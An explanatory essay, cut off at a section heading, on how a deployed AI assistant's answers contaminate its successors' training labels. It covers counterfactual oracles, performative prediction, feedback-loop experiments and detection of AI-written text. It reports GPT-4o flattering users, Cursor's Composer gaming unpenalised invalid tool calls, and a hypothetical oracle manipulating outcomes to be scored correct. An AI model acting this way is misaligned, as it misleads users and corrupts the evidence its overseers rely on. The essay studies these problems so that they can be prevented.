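# Keeping a deployed AI assistant's influence out of its training labels

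## How a deployed assistant's answers get into its next training labels

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company trains, releases to users and, after some months, replaces with a newer version. The newer version learns partly from data that people produced while the older one was in use. Many of those people had read the older model's answers, and some had copied, graded or acted on them. Deployment influence here means any causal effect that an answer given to real users has on what a later model learns to match.

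Developers treat training data as evidence about something other than the model, such as how people write, what they prefer, or what happened in the world. If the assistant has pulled the data toward its own answers, that evidence is weaker than it looks, and an early mistake can reappear in the data and seem to be confirmed. Developers can defend against this in four broad ways. They can remove AI-written text, use labelers who never see the deployed answer, use only labels fixed before deployment, or withhold the answer in a random share of cases. All four can be judged by the same standard, which is that the label should be what it would have been had nobody read the answer. This standard comes from the counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering system that earns reward only for answers nobody reads.

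### What a training label is

A training label is the target a model learns to match. Assistants go through several stages of training, each with a different kind of label.

In pretraining, the model is trained on a large amount of text to predict each word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The label for each prediction is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody has to write labels separately. The people who wrote a web page therefore also wrote its labels, as did any AI assistant that helped them.

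The next stage is tuning on reference answers, where the label is a complete example answer to a prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT as training on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". When an existing model writes the reference answer, its output becomes a label by design, without passing through a member of the public.

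Preference tuning uses a smaller label, a rater's choice of the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. Typically the developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. Learning from user feedback works in much the same way, but the judgments come from ordinary users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or show by their behavior whether the answer was useful. For questions about the future, the label can be an observed outcome.

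### One question, five routes

Suppose people ask a deployed assistant which software library will be used most next year. A library is a package of ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. There are two serious candidates, A and B, and the assistant tells everyone who asks that it will be A.

In the simplest case, somebody pastes the answer into a blog post, a crawler collects the post for the next round of pretraining, and "A" becomes the correct next word after "the most used library will be". This can happen without the developer intending it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained one of its base models only on web pages and e-books, yet Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*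 (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers also acknowledged to referees that a base model trained on the web will have taken in any AI-generated content already there, and that most other language models have too. According to Anthropic's training-content summary (2026), the crawl behind Claude Opus 5 ran from March 2024 to July 2026, a period when assistants were already in wide use.

The second route is through the rater. A rater choosing between an answer naming A and an answer naming B cannot look up which is correct, because next year's usage figures do not exist yet. The rater may instead rely on the deployed assistant's answer if it is on the screen, or open the assistant in another tab and ask it. Either way, the developer records a human judgment that is partly copied from the assistant's answer.

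User feedback is a third route, and its labels exist only because someone read the answer. A thumbs-up for "A" records that the user liked the answer, but it can hardly record that the answer was right when nobody will know for another year. Users can also like poor answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, alongside several other changes. The resulting model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behavior in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. A small test on live users before launch had looked good, as one would expect if users like agreement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

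*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast version of this loop. The coding-software company Cursor puts a version of its Composer model in front of users, converts their responses into rewards, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In one case, the model's behavior determined which labels existed. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because these commands carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue them on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

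An assistant's influence is harder to trace when it changes what people believe. A programmer reads the assistant's prediction that A will win, believes it, and half a year later writes that everybody is moving to A. A filter for machine-written text won't catch this because she used her own words, but without the assistant she might have written about B. Text that people no longer write also matters. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that observed declining activity on public question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT's release. Whatever those programmers would have told each other about A and B is now missing from the crawl.

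The last route is adoption. Programmers hear that library A will be the most used, choose it for that reason, and so make it the most used. Increasingly, they don't need to hear this, because the assistant chooses the library when it writes the code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes AI as a substitute for developers' direct engagement with the projects whose code they use. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests such as "add user authentication", never naming a tool, and recorded what it picked. For building and testing code automatically, it picked GitHub Actions in 152 of the 162 responses with a clear choice. Its first choice was never Redux, a well-established library for managing an application's state. Ong and Vikati's firm sells measurements like these to tool makers, so it has some interest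 in the agent looking powerful. But they acknowledge the main gap in the evidence, which is that a tool the agent picks 90% of the time may be better or may just appear more often in its training data.

An assistant's predictions can also differ from what it installs. Twist and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, and found that the libraries the models recommended in prose were a weak guide to the ones they used when writing code. In code they relied heavily on established libraries. In up to 45% of tasks, a model used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, where the reference solution did not. So the assistant might tell people that B has a bright future while installing A in their projects, and next year's usage figures would reflect the installs. Twist and colleagues worry about a vicious cycle in which newer projects lose ground as models train on generated code, but their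 experiment measures only the models' preference for established libraries.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Adoption is an instance of performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes the thing predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language: saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one. The paper's examples include a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

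A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, making itself more or less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples of both. A video that a platform predicts people will like gets a prominent place and therefore more views, while a road that a navigation service predicts will be clear fills up with the drivers it sends there. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this worry in 1928, arguing that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. He thought this set social events apart from natural ones. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer by showing that if the outcome responds to the published forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will come true after publication.

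That is reassuring for a forecaster who wants to be right, but much less so for a developer who wants clean labels, because a forecast that comes true after publication might not have come true without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways for a model to reach low error. It can learn the existing patterns in the world, or it can steer the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. If the assistant says A and A wins, the usage figures are accurate but do not show whether A would have won anyway. Retraining may not expose the problem either, because it can settle on a model that fits the data its own deployment produces.

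No prediction can change the answer to a question such as 4,817 + 2,964. The sum is 7,781 whatever any assistant says, which rules out adoption but leaves the other four routes open. If the deployed assistant answers 7,681, people can paste the error onto web pages, a hurried rater can accept it, users can give it a thumbs-up, and a few can believe it and repeat it in their own writing. Anyone with a calculator can still recover the right label for the sum. The library question has no such check, because there is no independent record of what would have happened that year if the assistant had not answered.

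### Experiments on the loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an example in which photographs of hospital staff show no visible difference between doctors and nurses, and two-thirds of those in the training set are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will call every new photograph a nurse. If users post as many of these machine-labeled photographs as there were originals, the next training set is 83% nurses. A model that instead answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged. An assistant that names library A to everyone because 60% of the web favors A can increase A's share of the next training set in the same way as the first model.

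Taori and Hashimoto then ran the loop on real models, retraining each on a growing mix of human and machine labels. The results depended heavily on how closely the first model reproduced the proportions in its training data. In a task of recognizing animals and objects, where the fit was close, the bias they tracked grew by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels. In a task of describing people in photographs, the fit was poor. For activities that the data already associated with women, the people in the data were women 70% of the time, but the first model answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds with 80% machine labels, the figure was 97%. Raising the human share of new labels from 20% to 50% only lowered this to 95%. They also proved an upper limit on the drift. The limit rises with the first model's misfit and falls as the human share of new labels grows.

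In this set-up, however, the human labels always come from the same source, which the model does not influence. The study therefore covers only model answers being pasted into the training labels. It does not cover cases where the model changes what labelers believe or changes the outcomes being labeled.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that includes users' reactions to the model. The loop is "self-consuming" because each model generates the text its successor trains on, and "performative" because people the model serves less well gradually stop using it. The experimenters simulated this reaction without real users by dividing the prompts into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and cutting the disadvantaged group's share on a fixed schedule. They compared tuning the previous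 model further with starting again from the base model each time.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, models continued news articles, and the share of prompts from left-leaning outlets fell from 40% to 22% over three generations. In the second, models trained on a mix of factual instructions and creative writing, and the creative share fell from 20% to zero over five generations. The third used easy mathematics problems from school exams and hard ones from olympiads, and the hard share fell from 40% to 20%. The first two tasks measure preference bias, a tilt in the output toward the advantaged group. The mathematics task measures disparate bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems.

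Preference bias rose. For the news task the score is the fraction of continuations that a classifier judges right-leaning on a balanced test set, so that 0.5 is neutral. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues obtained these scores:

| How the successor is built | Training text | First model | After three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further tuning of the previous model | Model-written | 0.559 | 0.714 |
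| Further tuning of the previous model | Human-written | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Fresh start from the base model | Model-written | 0.559 | 0.649 |
| Fresh start from the base model | Human-written | 0.559 | 0.609 |

The rows with human-written text are the control, because the mix of prompts shifts there too. With further tuning, the score moved by about 0.04 when only the mix shifted and by 0.155 when the model also wrote the text. With a fresh start, these two changes are much closer in size.

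The contribution of the simulated user reaction is less clear. In a run with the older Llama 2 7B, the bias score rose from 0.580 to 0.706 with the same prompts reused every time, to 0.740 with new prompts and a shrinking left-leaning share of users, and to 0.746 with new prompts and a constant share. The departure of left-leaning users therefore cannot explain the larger rise with new prompts in that run. The rise also depends on the kind of label. When the experimenters trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on the text itself, bias fell slightly. They chose those pairs with an automatic fluency score, so the result is weak evidence about human raters who have seen the assistant's answer.

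Disparate bias fell, but this was mostly not an improvement, because the gap between easy and hard mathematics problems narrowed while overall accuracy was falling. Wang and colleagues show the fall in disparate bias as curves and give no summary figure to compare with the rise in preference bias.

Their remedy is to have the model write at least four continuations for each prompt and keep the best according to a scoring rule, with extra draws for the disadvantaged group. The rule scores fluency and similarity to the article's real continuation. On the news task, this controlled bias better than the four alternatives they tried. On the creative-writing task, it came second to keeping all earlier data, including the original human text. It is a sensible way to manage a loop that a developer has already decided to run, but it requires real continuations, which are labels the model has not influenced.

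### Which defense targets which route

Removing AI-written text is aimed at answers that people paste into their own writing. Using labelers who never see the deployed assistant's answer prevents it from influencing their labels, and a developer can also use their judgments in place of thumbs-up data. Withholding the answer in a random share of cases is aimed at the effects of people acting on it. In those cases, the answer can't affect what happens, and users can't rate it because they never receive it.

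Using only labels fixed before deployment blocks all five routes for the model in question, because an answer cannot change a label that already exists. It also addresses belief more directly than the other three defenses. However, it cannot help with the library question itself, because next year's usage figures will arrive only after people have spent a year asking the assistant.

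## The standard: labels as they would be if nobody had read the answer

A developer who wants to know how far deployment influence has moved a label needs something to compare the label with. The counterfactual oracle provides this. In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual version in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2018. They worried that a powerful oracle might manipulate people through its answers. That is a more dramatic problem than a polluted training set, but the causal loop is the same. People read an answer, act on it, and so change the outcome the developer uses to score that answer.

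In ordinary supervised learning, a model trains on questions that come with correct answers. These labels come from an independent source, so the model's output during training cannot change them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can fail. Suppose a system predicts share prices, and its developer records each label after people have traded on the prediction. If the system predicts that a share will be worthless within a week and enough investors trust it, the company may go bankrupt, and the prediction will be scored as correct.

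### The erasure rule

Take the question of what a company's profit will be next year. Call the profit F and the oracle's answer o. The procedure has four steps:

1. The oracle produces o, and a computer stores it without showing it to anyone.
2. A random draw determines whether the erasure event, E, happens.
3. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. Once the profit is known, an automatic system compares it with o and gives the oracle a score.
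4. If E does not happen, people read o and use it as they like. The oracle's reward is then zero, however accurate the answer turns out to be.

The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o). The indicator I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S(F, o) is the score for answering o when the profit turns out to be F.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the rule by drawing arrows from causes to effects. An answer can earn reward by steering the world only if one arrow runs from the answer to the outcome and another from the outcome to the reward, and the two are never present together. When people read the answer, it can affect the outcome, but the outcome can't affect the reward because the reward is always zero. The outcome does affect the reward when nobody reads the answer, but then the answer can't affect the outcome.

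The score has to be a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose she thinks library A has a 60% chance of being next year's most used, and her score is the probability she gave to the winner. Her average score is 0.52 if she reports 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.6 if she reports 100%. If she instead receives a penalty equal to the square of one minus the probability she gave the winner, her average penalty is 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.4 if she reports 100%.

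For a single number such as a profit, the usual choice is to penalize the squared error. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure times its expected score given erasure, since all other cases contribute zero. Given erasure, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²

Here Var is the variance, and E(F | E) is the expected profit given erasure (the first E stands for "expected value", the second for the erasure event). Nobody reads o in these cases, so o cannot affect the variance or the expected profit. The best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), which makes the second part zero. The probability of erasure scales the reward but does not change which answer is best, so in theory erasures can be rare.

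When the developer scores answers that people have read, both parts of the formula depend on o. An answer can then reduce the error by moving the expected profit toward itself or by making the profit less variable. The bankruptcy forecast does both, because a bankrupt company's share price is easy to predict.

E(F | E) therefore defines the average of a clean label for this kind of question. It may not be the number a user most wants. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes. But E(F | E) is the number a developer needs to get evidence about the world that the model hasn't influenced.

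### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the rule in a simulation in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 companies. A company earns its baseline profit if nobody reads the prediction, and 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction if people do. If the baseline and the prediction are both 6 million, the company earns 6 million when nobody reads the prediction and 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 million when people do.

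As training went on, the oracle's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others. This is the desired result, because the oracle had learned the baselines and publication moves profits away from them. For the company with a baseline of 6, the remaining error of 1.8 is the effect of the answer.

A developer who judged the oracle by the accuracy of its published forecasts might draw the opposite conclusion. A published forecast of 10.5 would have no error, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but it would be 75% above what the company would have earned if nobody had read it.

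The simulation used an invented feedback rule, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real people respond to forecasts. But it confirms that a learning system can find the baselines when it gets no reward for the cases people read.

### The same rule in machine learning

Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a system that maximizes a reward, whereas much of an assistant's training consists of matching labels. Dai (2019) adapts their design to label matching in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The adapted design combines supervised training, independent labeling, online learning and random selection of training cases.

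In supervised training, a simple automatic procedure measures the distance between the stored answer and the label, so nobody has to look at the answer to score it. Dai originally thought this would rule out tampering with the score. He changed his mind after a commenter pointed out that the comparison still takes place on a physical machine. That objection raises a question about what a trained model aims at rather than about the labels.

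Independent labeling matters most for keeping out deployment influence. The oracle's answer must stay isolated until scoring so that it cannot affect the label, though labelers may see the question. Dai notes that people usually take this independence for granted in supervised learning. That is safe for a fixed set of labeled photographs, but not once labelers use the assistant or the label is an outcome that the assistant's users can change.

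Online learning means that training never stops, so the system can adjust as the world changes, though it may perform badly while it adjusts. The developer cannot collect one clean dataset and stop there, because questions about next year's libraries will need labels made next year.

The last ingredient, random selection, comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In his *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the developer labels a random subset of the cases that arise in use, selecting them only after the system has decided what to do. If the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, it cannot treat training cases differently from the rest, so good behavior on the training cases is good evidence of good behavior on the others. Dai translates Armstrong's "erasure" as the selection of a case for training. Christiano expects the full procedure to be more than most practical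 settings need. He values it as a limiting case, because if a demanding version is feasible, people will probably find some version that works.

Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* applies the idea to human supervision. Before each action, the system consults a person with a very small probability, for example 0.001%. Otherwise it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Because the feedback may arrive long afterward, the person can spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds. One person could oversee thousands of machines. Christiano would keep the probability above zero because the overseers need practice and the predictor needs some direct observations of them.

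Random selection and independent labeling solve different problems, and a developer can easily have one without the other. If a rater checks one in every 100,000 answers, chosen at random, with the assistant's answer on the screen, the sample is representative, but the labels may be partly copied from the assistant. If the developer instead uses an old exam with an answer key, no deployed answer has influenced the key, but the questions may look nothing like what users ask. Christiano's guarantee concerns the similarity of the cases and doesn't by itself imply that the labels are free of the assistant's influence.

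### Three grades of independence

"Had nobody read the answer" is clear for one oracle with one reader, but an assistant answers the same question for many people, so we need to specify which answers the phrase covers. Answer-level independence means that the label does not depend on the model's answer to this question on this occasion. Model-level independence means that the label does not depend on any answer the deployed model has given to anyone. An AI-free label is one that no AI assistant from any developer has influenced. Each condition implies the weaker ones before it.

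The erasure rule guarantees only answer-level independence. One can see this from the condition in Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, where he adapts the design to a system that predicts the next observation in a sequence and has no reward function. The system receives a history h, which contains past observations and its own past predictions. A special message e means that nobody will see its next prediction. If nothing leaks, any two possible predictions p and p′ satisfy

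P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′)

This condition compares two values of the current prediction while holding the history fixed. The history includes earlier predictions, even those that people read. If last year's forecast led half the industry to adopt library A, this year's usage figures reflect that, and the condition still holds. The condition also allows the absence of a published forecast to affect the label. If investors expect a forecast and panic when none appears, the label includes the panic, which is the same whatever the hidden forecast was.

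The difference is just as large within a single year. Suppose a million people ask the assistant whether A or B will be the most used library, and the developer withholds the answer from a thousand of them at random. Each of the thousand cases nearly has answer-level independence, because one programmer's choice hardly affects the total. But the other 999,000 people have read "A", and all thousand cases get the same label, the usage figure after those people have acted. Training only on the withheld cases would be almost as bad as training on the rest. The 26 companies don't have this problem because each company's profit depends only on its own baseline and the prediction about that company.

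To get model-level independence here, the developer would have to withhold the answer about A and B from everyone and wait for the effects of earlier answers to fade. Even then, programmers could ask another company's assistant. A commenter on Dai's post raised a similar worry about several oracles that learn from one another's effects. Model-level independence may be enough if the developer only wants to stop its own model's mistakes from returning as apparent confirmation, but not if the other assistants make the same mistakes, which is likely when they have learned from much the same web pages or from one another's output.

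A thumbs-up exists only because somebody read the answer, so user feedback has no version unaffected by the answer to recover. The standard makes sense only for labels that could have existed without the deployed answer, such as a rater's judgment of which answer is right, the next word in a text, or an observed outcome.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer proposal, related to the counterfactual oracle, that has the same gap between one model and the next. It proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing in the procedure may reward, penalize or select a model because of what its deployed answers cause. The training data stays fixed during each run, so the effects of deployment cannot feed back into that run. However, the developer may add those effects to the data for a later run. If the first predictor's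 answers led programmers to switch to A, its successor learns from usage figures that include the switch.

Their design offers some protection against copied text. It records most sources as claims, with the author and date, rather than as facts. If a blog post repeated the assistant's forecast, it would record the forecast as the blogger's claim. But it would record next year's usage figures as fact because they are a direct measurement, even though the assistant helped to produce them.

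### How much a leak matters

No large developer can expect every label to meet the standard, so it helps to know what happens when some don't. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, provides a simple model of the feedback. For any given question, the average label after deployment is

αf + βh

where f is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the deployed model, and h is the deployed prediction. The number α is the weight of the stable signal. The number β is the feedback strength: how far the label moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit. On a video platform, for example, f might be the quality of a video and h the watch time that the platform predicts for it.

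The 26 companies fit this model when people read the predictions, with α = 0.7, β = 0.6 and f equal to the baseline. Suppose a developer ignores the erasure rule and keeps retraining on cases where people read the prediction. The first model correctly predicts the baseline of 6. After people read that prediction, the profit is 7.8, so the second model predicts 7.8. That prediction raises the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and the next one raises it to 9.53. Each increase is 0.6 times as large as the one before, and the predictions approach αf / (1 − β) = 10.5, the forecast that comes true when people read it.

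A developer would see the error shrink with each version and then vanish. Much of the research on performative prediction is about when retraining settles like this. Earlier analyses assumed weak feedback. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of all versions so far, each trained on the whole history of data, is stable even without that assumption. But stability is not the standard here, because 10.5 is stable but far from 6.

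Now suppose that only some of the labels are contaminated. Call the leak share ε: the fraction of training labels that deployed answers have influenced. The following calculation extends Hardt's model and does not appear in his paper. It assumes squared loss and unlimited data, so that each new model predicts the average label exactly. It also assumes that leaks are unrelated to the question, that the model cannot tell leaked labels from clean ones, and that α and β stay constant. Clean labels average f and leaked ones average αf + βh, so the next model predicts

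(1 − ε)f + ε(αf + βh)

Setting this equal to h gives the prediction at which retraining stops changing anything. Its error, relative to the true f, is

ε(α + β − 1) / (1 − εβ)

provided that εβ lies between −1 and 1. With the values from the simulation, and a first model that is exactly right, this gives:

| Leak share ε | Error after one retraining | Error in the limit | Final prediction for a true 6 |
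|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 21% | 7.29 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 3.2% | 6.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6.02 |

When the leak share ε is high, most of the harm comes from compounding. The error after one retraining is proportional to ε, and compounding divides it by 1 − εβ. This multiplies the error by 2.5 when every label has leaked, but by only 1.06 when a tenth have. Cutting the leak share from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the final error by more than two-thirds, while halving an already low share only about halves the error. Even imperfect defenses can help substantially. In this example, a filter or a group of uninfluenced labelers that deals with 90% of the leaks would leave an error of about 3%.

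The result depends on moderate feedback. If β were 1.5, with the other values unchanged, a leak share of 0.1 would produce an error of 14%, and a share of 0.5 an error of 240%. At a leak share of two-thirds or more, the predictions would grow without limit from version to version. Armstrong and O'Rorke chose the values 0.7 and 0.6 for a simulation and did not measure them in any assistant.

The assumption that leaks are unrelated to the question is probably the least realistic one. Suppose a tenth of all labels have leaked, all on the same tenth of questions. Those questions then have a leak share of 1 and an error of 75%, while the others have no error. The average error is 7.5%, compared with 3.2% if the leaks were spread evenly, and it falls entirely on the topics where people rely on the assistant most. A developer who knows only the overall leak share can't tell whether the leaks are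 concentrated or spread evenly. Hardt shows that it doesn't matter if deployment changes how often people ask each question, as long as every question still appears.

Leaks do no lasting harm if α + β = 1, because the numerator is then zero and the limit is f whatever the leak share (so long as retraining converges). In this case the label is a weighted average of the truth and the model's prediction, so a correct model stays correct and a wrong one slowly improves. Hardt's results on mixtures of real and machine-generated text are of this kind. The companies are different because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so publication pushes profits up even when the forecast was right.

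### Rankings can survive strong feedback

Hardt is more optimistic about retraining than these errors suggest. His main result is that retraining can recover the direction of the stable signal even when feedback is very strong. The direction is the pattern of predictions across all questions, ignoring a common scale. If a model predicts 12 and 6 where the truth is 6 and 3, it has the direction right and the level wrong. The limit of 10.5 in the example above is also wrong only in level, because retraining multiplies every company's baseline by the same 1.75.

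With strong feedback, ordinary retraining never converges. For α = 0.7 and β = 1.5, the prediction for a company with a true profit of 6 rises to 13.2, then 24, then 40.2. Hardt's remedy is regularization, here a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which divides every new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever β is positive and smaller than 1 + δ, so setting δ to twice β is always enough. With δ = 3, companies with true profits of 6 and 3 end up with predictions of 1.68 and 0.84. These predictions are useless as forecasts of profit, but their ranking and ratio are correct.

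Normalization is an alternative when only the ranking matters. After each retraining, the developer rescales all predictions to a fixed overall size. Hardt proves that the angle between the predictions and the stable signal then shrinks toward zero for any positive feedback strength, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal. The tangent of half the angle shrinks by at least a factor of β / (α + β) per round. In his example, clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. The factor is then 0.9, and reducing the tangent to a tenth of its starting value can take 22 rounds. That would take under five days for a company that ships a new model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, and 11 years for one that ships every six months.

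For the library question, a correct ranking would be enough. But Hardt's guarantee for rankings requires feedback to be equally strong for every item, which may not hold. For example, one company might have a true profit of 6 and a feedback strength of 0.2, and another a true profit of 5 and a feedback strength of 0.6, both with α = 0.7. Without regularization, his formulas give limits of 5.25 and 8.75, which is the wrong order. A penalty above 1.6 restores the order in this example, but no penalty helps if the weight α also varies enough to reverse the order of αf.

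Another difficulty is that assistants often name only their first choice. Suppose that without any assistant, 45% of programmers would use A and 55% would use B. The first version of the assistant, trained on older web data, estimates A's share at 60%. One programmer in five follows the assistant, and the others choose as they would have anyway. If the assistant gives its estimated shares and its followers split in the same proportions, A gets 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%, and the next version correctly ranks B first. If the assistant names only A, all its followers choose A, which gets 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100% = 56%. The next version also recommends A, and nothing corrects the error. The same thing happened in Taori and Hashimoto's example of the hospital photographs.

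### Estimating the feedback strength

A developer who knew α and β could in principle calculate the clean label from a contaminated one. Hardt shows how to estimate β from three consecutive versions of a model, even if the predictions have not settled. In his model, each change in the prediction is β times the previous change, so dividing a change by the one before it gives β. For the company with a baseline of 6, the versions predict 6, 7.8 and 8.88. The changes are 1.8 and 1.08, so β is 1.08 / 1.8 = 0.6. (With regularization, β is this ratio times 1 + δ.)

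The same numbers also give αf, which is 7.8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.2. This is what the company would earn if the deployed model published a forecast of zero. The clean label is 6, which is what the company earns if the model publishes nothing. To get from 4.2 to 6, the developer has to know α, and the sequence of versions can't be used to separate α from f. Hardt can fix the scale by convention, by giving the stable signal a length of one, but this recovers only the pattern across questions. If α is the same for all the companies, one profit of 6 from a case where nobody read the forecast shows that α is 4.2 / 6 = 0.7, and the developer can then work out every other baseline.

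The larger problem is drift, because the method attributes every change between versions to feedback and fails if the world changes for other reasons. Suppose the company's baseline rises from 6 to 6.6 after the first retraining. The third version then predicts 0.7 × 6.6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 9.3, and the changes are 1.8 and 1.5. The estimate of β becomes 0.83 instead of 0.6, and the estimate of αf becomes 2.8, although its true value is now 4.62. A 10% change in the baseline makes the feedback look much stronger and the stable signal much weaker. Hardt notes that if the signal or the feedback strength changes over time, the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates β without further assumptions about how they change.

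Drift is normal for an assistant that gets a new version every few months, since libraries gain and lose users for many reasons besides what an assistant recommends. Comparing read and unread cases from the same months avoids this problem, provided that answers in the read cases don't affect the unread ones. The drift is then the same in both groups, so the gap between their average labels, 1.8 for the first forecast in the example, is the effect of the answer.

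## Detecting and removing AI-written text

Provenance filtering means excluding training data according to where it came from. Applied to AI-written text, it is the most direct way to lower the leak share, because it targets the answers that people paste onto web pages. The developer first estimates how much of the corpus is AI-written, then chooses a signal that separates AI text from human text, sets a threshold on that signal, and deletes or down-weights the documents beyond it. (A down-weighted document stays in the corpus, but the model trains on it less often.)

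### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI wrote or edited. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for language models. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, so a developer who relies on university and government pages has much less AI text to remove.

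Nobody can observe this share directly, and the fraction of pages that a detector flags can be far from it. Let s be the true AI share, r the detection rate (the fraction of AI pages the detector flags) and p the false-positive rate (the fraction of human pages it flags). The flagged fraction is then q = sr + (1 − s)p, which gives

s = (q − p) / (r − p)

If a detector with a 72% detection rate flags 30% of pages, the true share of AI-written pages is 38% if its false-positive rate is 4.5%, but only 3.4% if that rate is 28.5%. Visokay and colleagues measured both false-positive rates for a single detector, on English-only and bilingual pages respectively, using pages from before 2022, when AI text was still rare. Their own estimate corrects for detector errors in a more elaborate way, with two detectors and error rates that vary by language, page length and type of site.

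### Four kinds of signal

A statistical detector measures how predictable a text is by running a language model over it and recording the probability of each word given the words before it. AI-generated text tends to consist of high-probability words, so it has low perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Some human writing is predictable too, and some prompts make any reply look unusual. A detector called Binoculars therefore divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how much the predictions of two related models differ.

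A trained classifier learns from examples with known authorship. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero report whether a text is human, AI or mixed. A classifier can pick up patterns nobody specified, but these may be specific to the AI models in its training set. Developers can now also use a general-purpose model as a detector by giving it a document and asking who wrote it.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the AI system adds as it generates text. In a common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to randomly divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each word, and slightly favors green words. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green words. Ordinary text should be about half green. If 130 of 200 words are green, the excess is 30 words, or 4.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than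 once in 50,000 texts. The false-positive rate can therefore be calculated and doesn't depend on the writer's style. The method works only for systems whose makers add a watermark and share the key or a detection service. The pattern is weak in short or heavily edited texts, and in text such as code, where there may be only one sensible next word.

A signed origin record is a statement, attached to a file, of which program or person produced it and when. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the content has changed. Checking takes very little computation, but copying a paragraph into a blog post leaves the record behind, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. A valid record can also mislead, because a person can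 sign text that an assistant wrote.

### How often detectors are wrong

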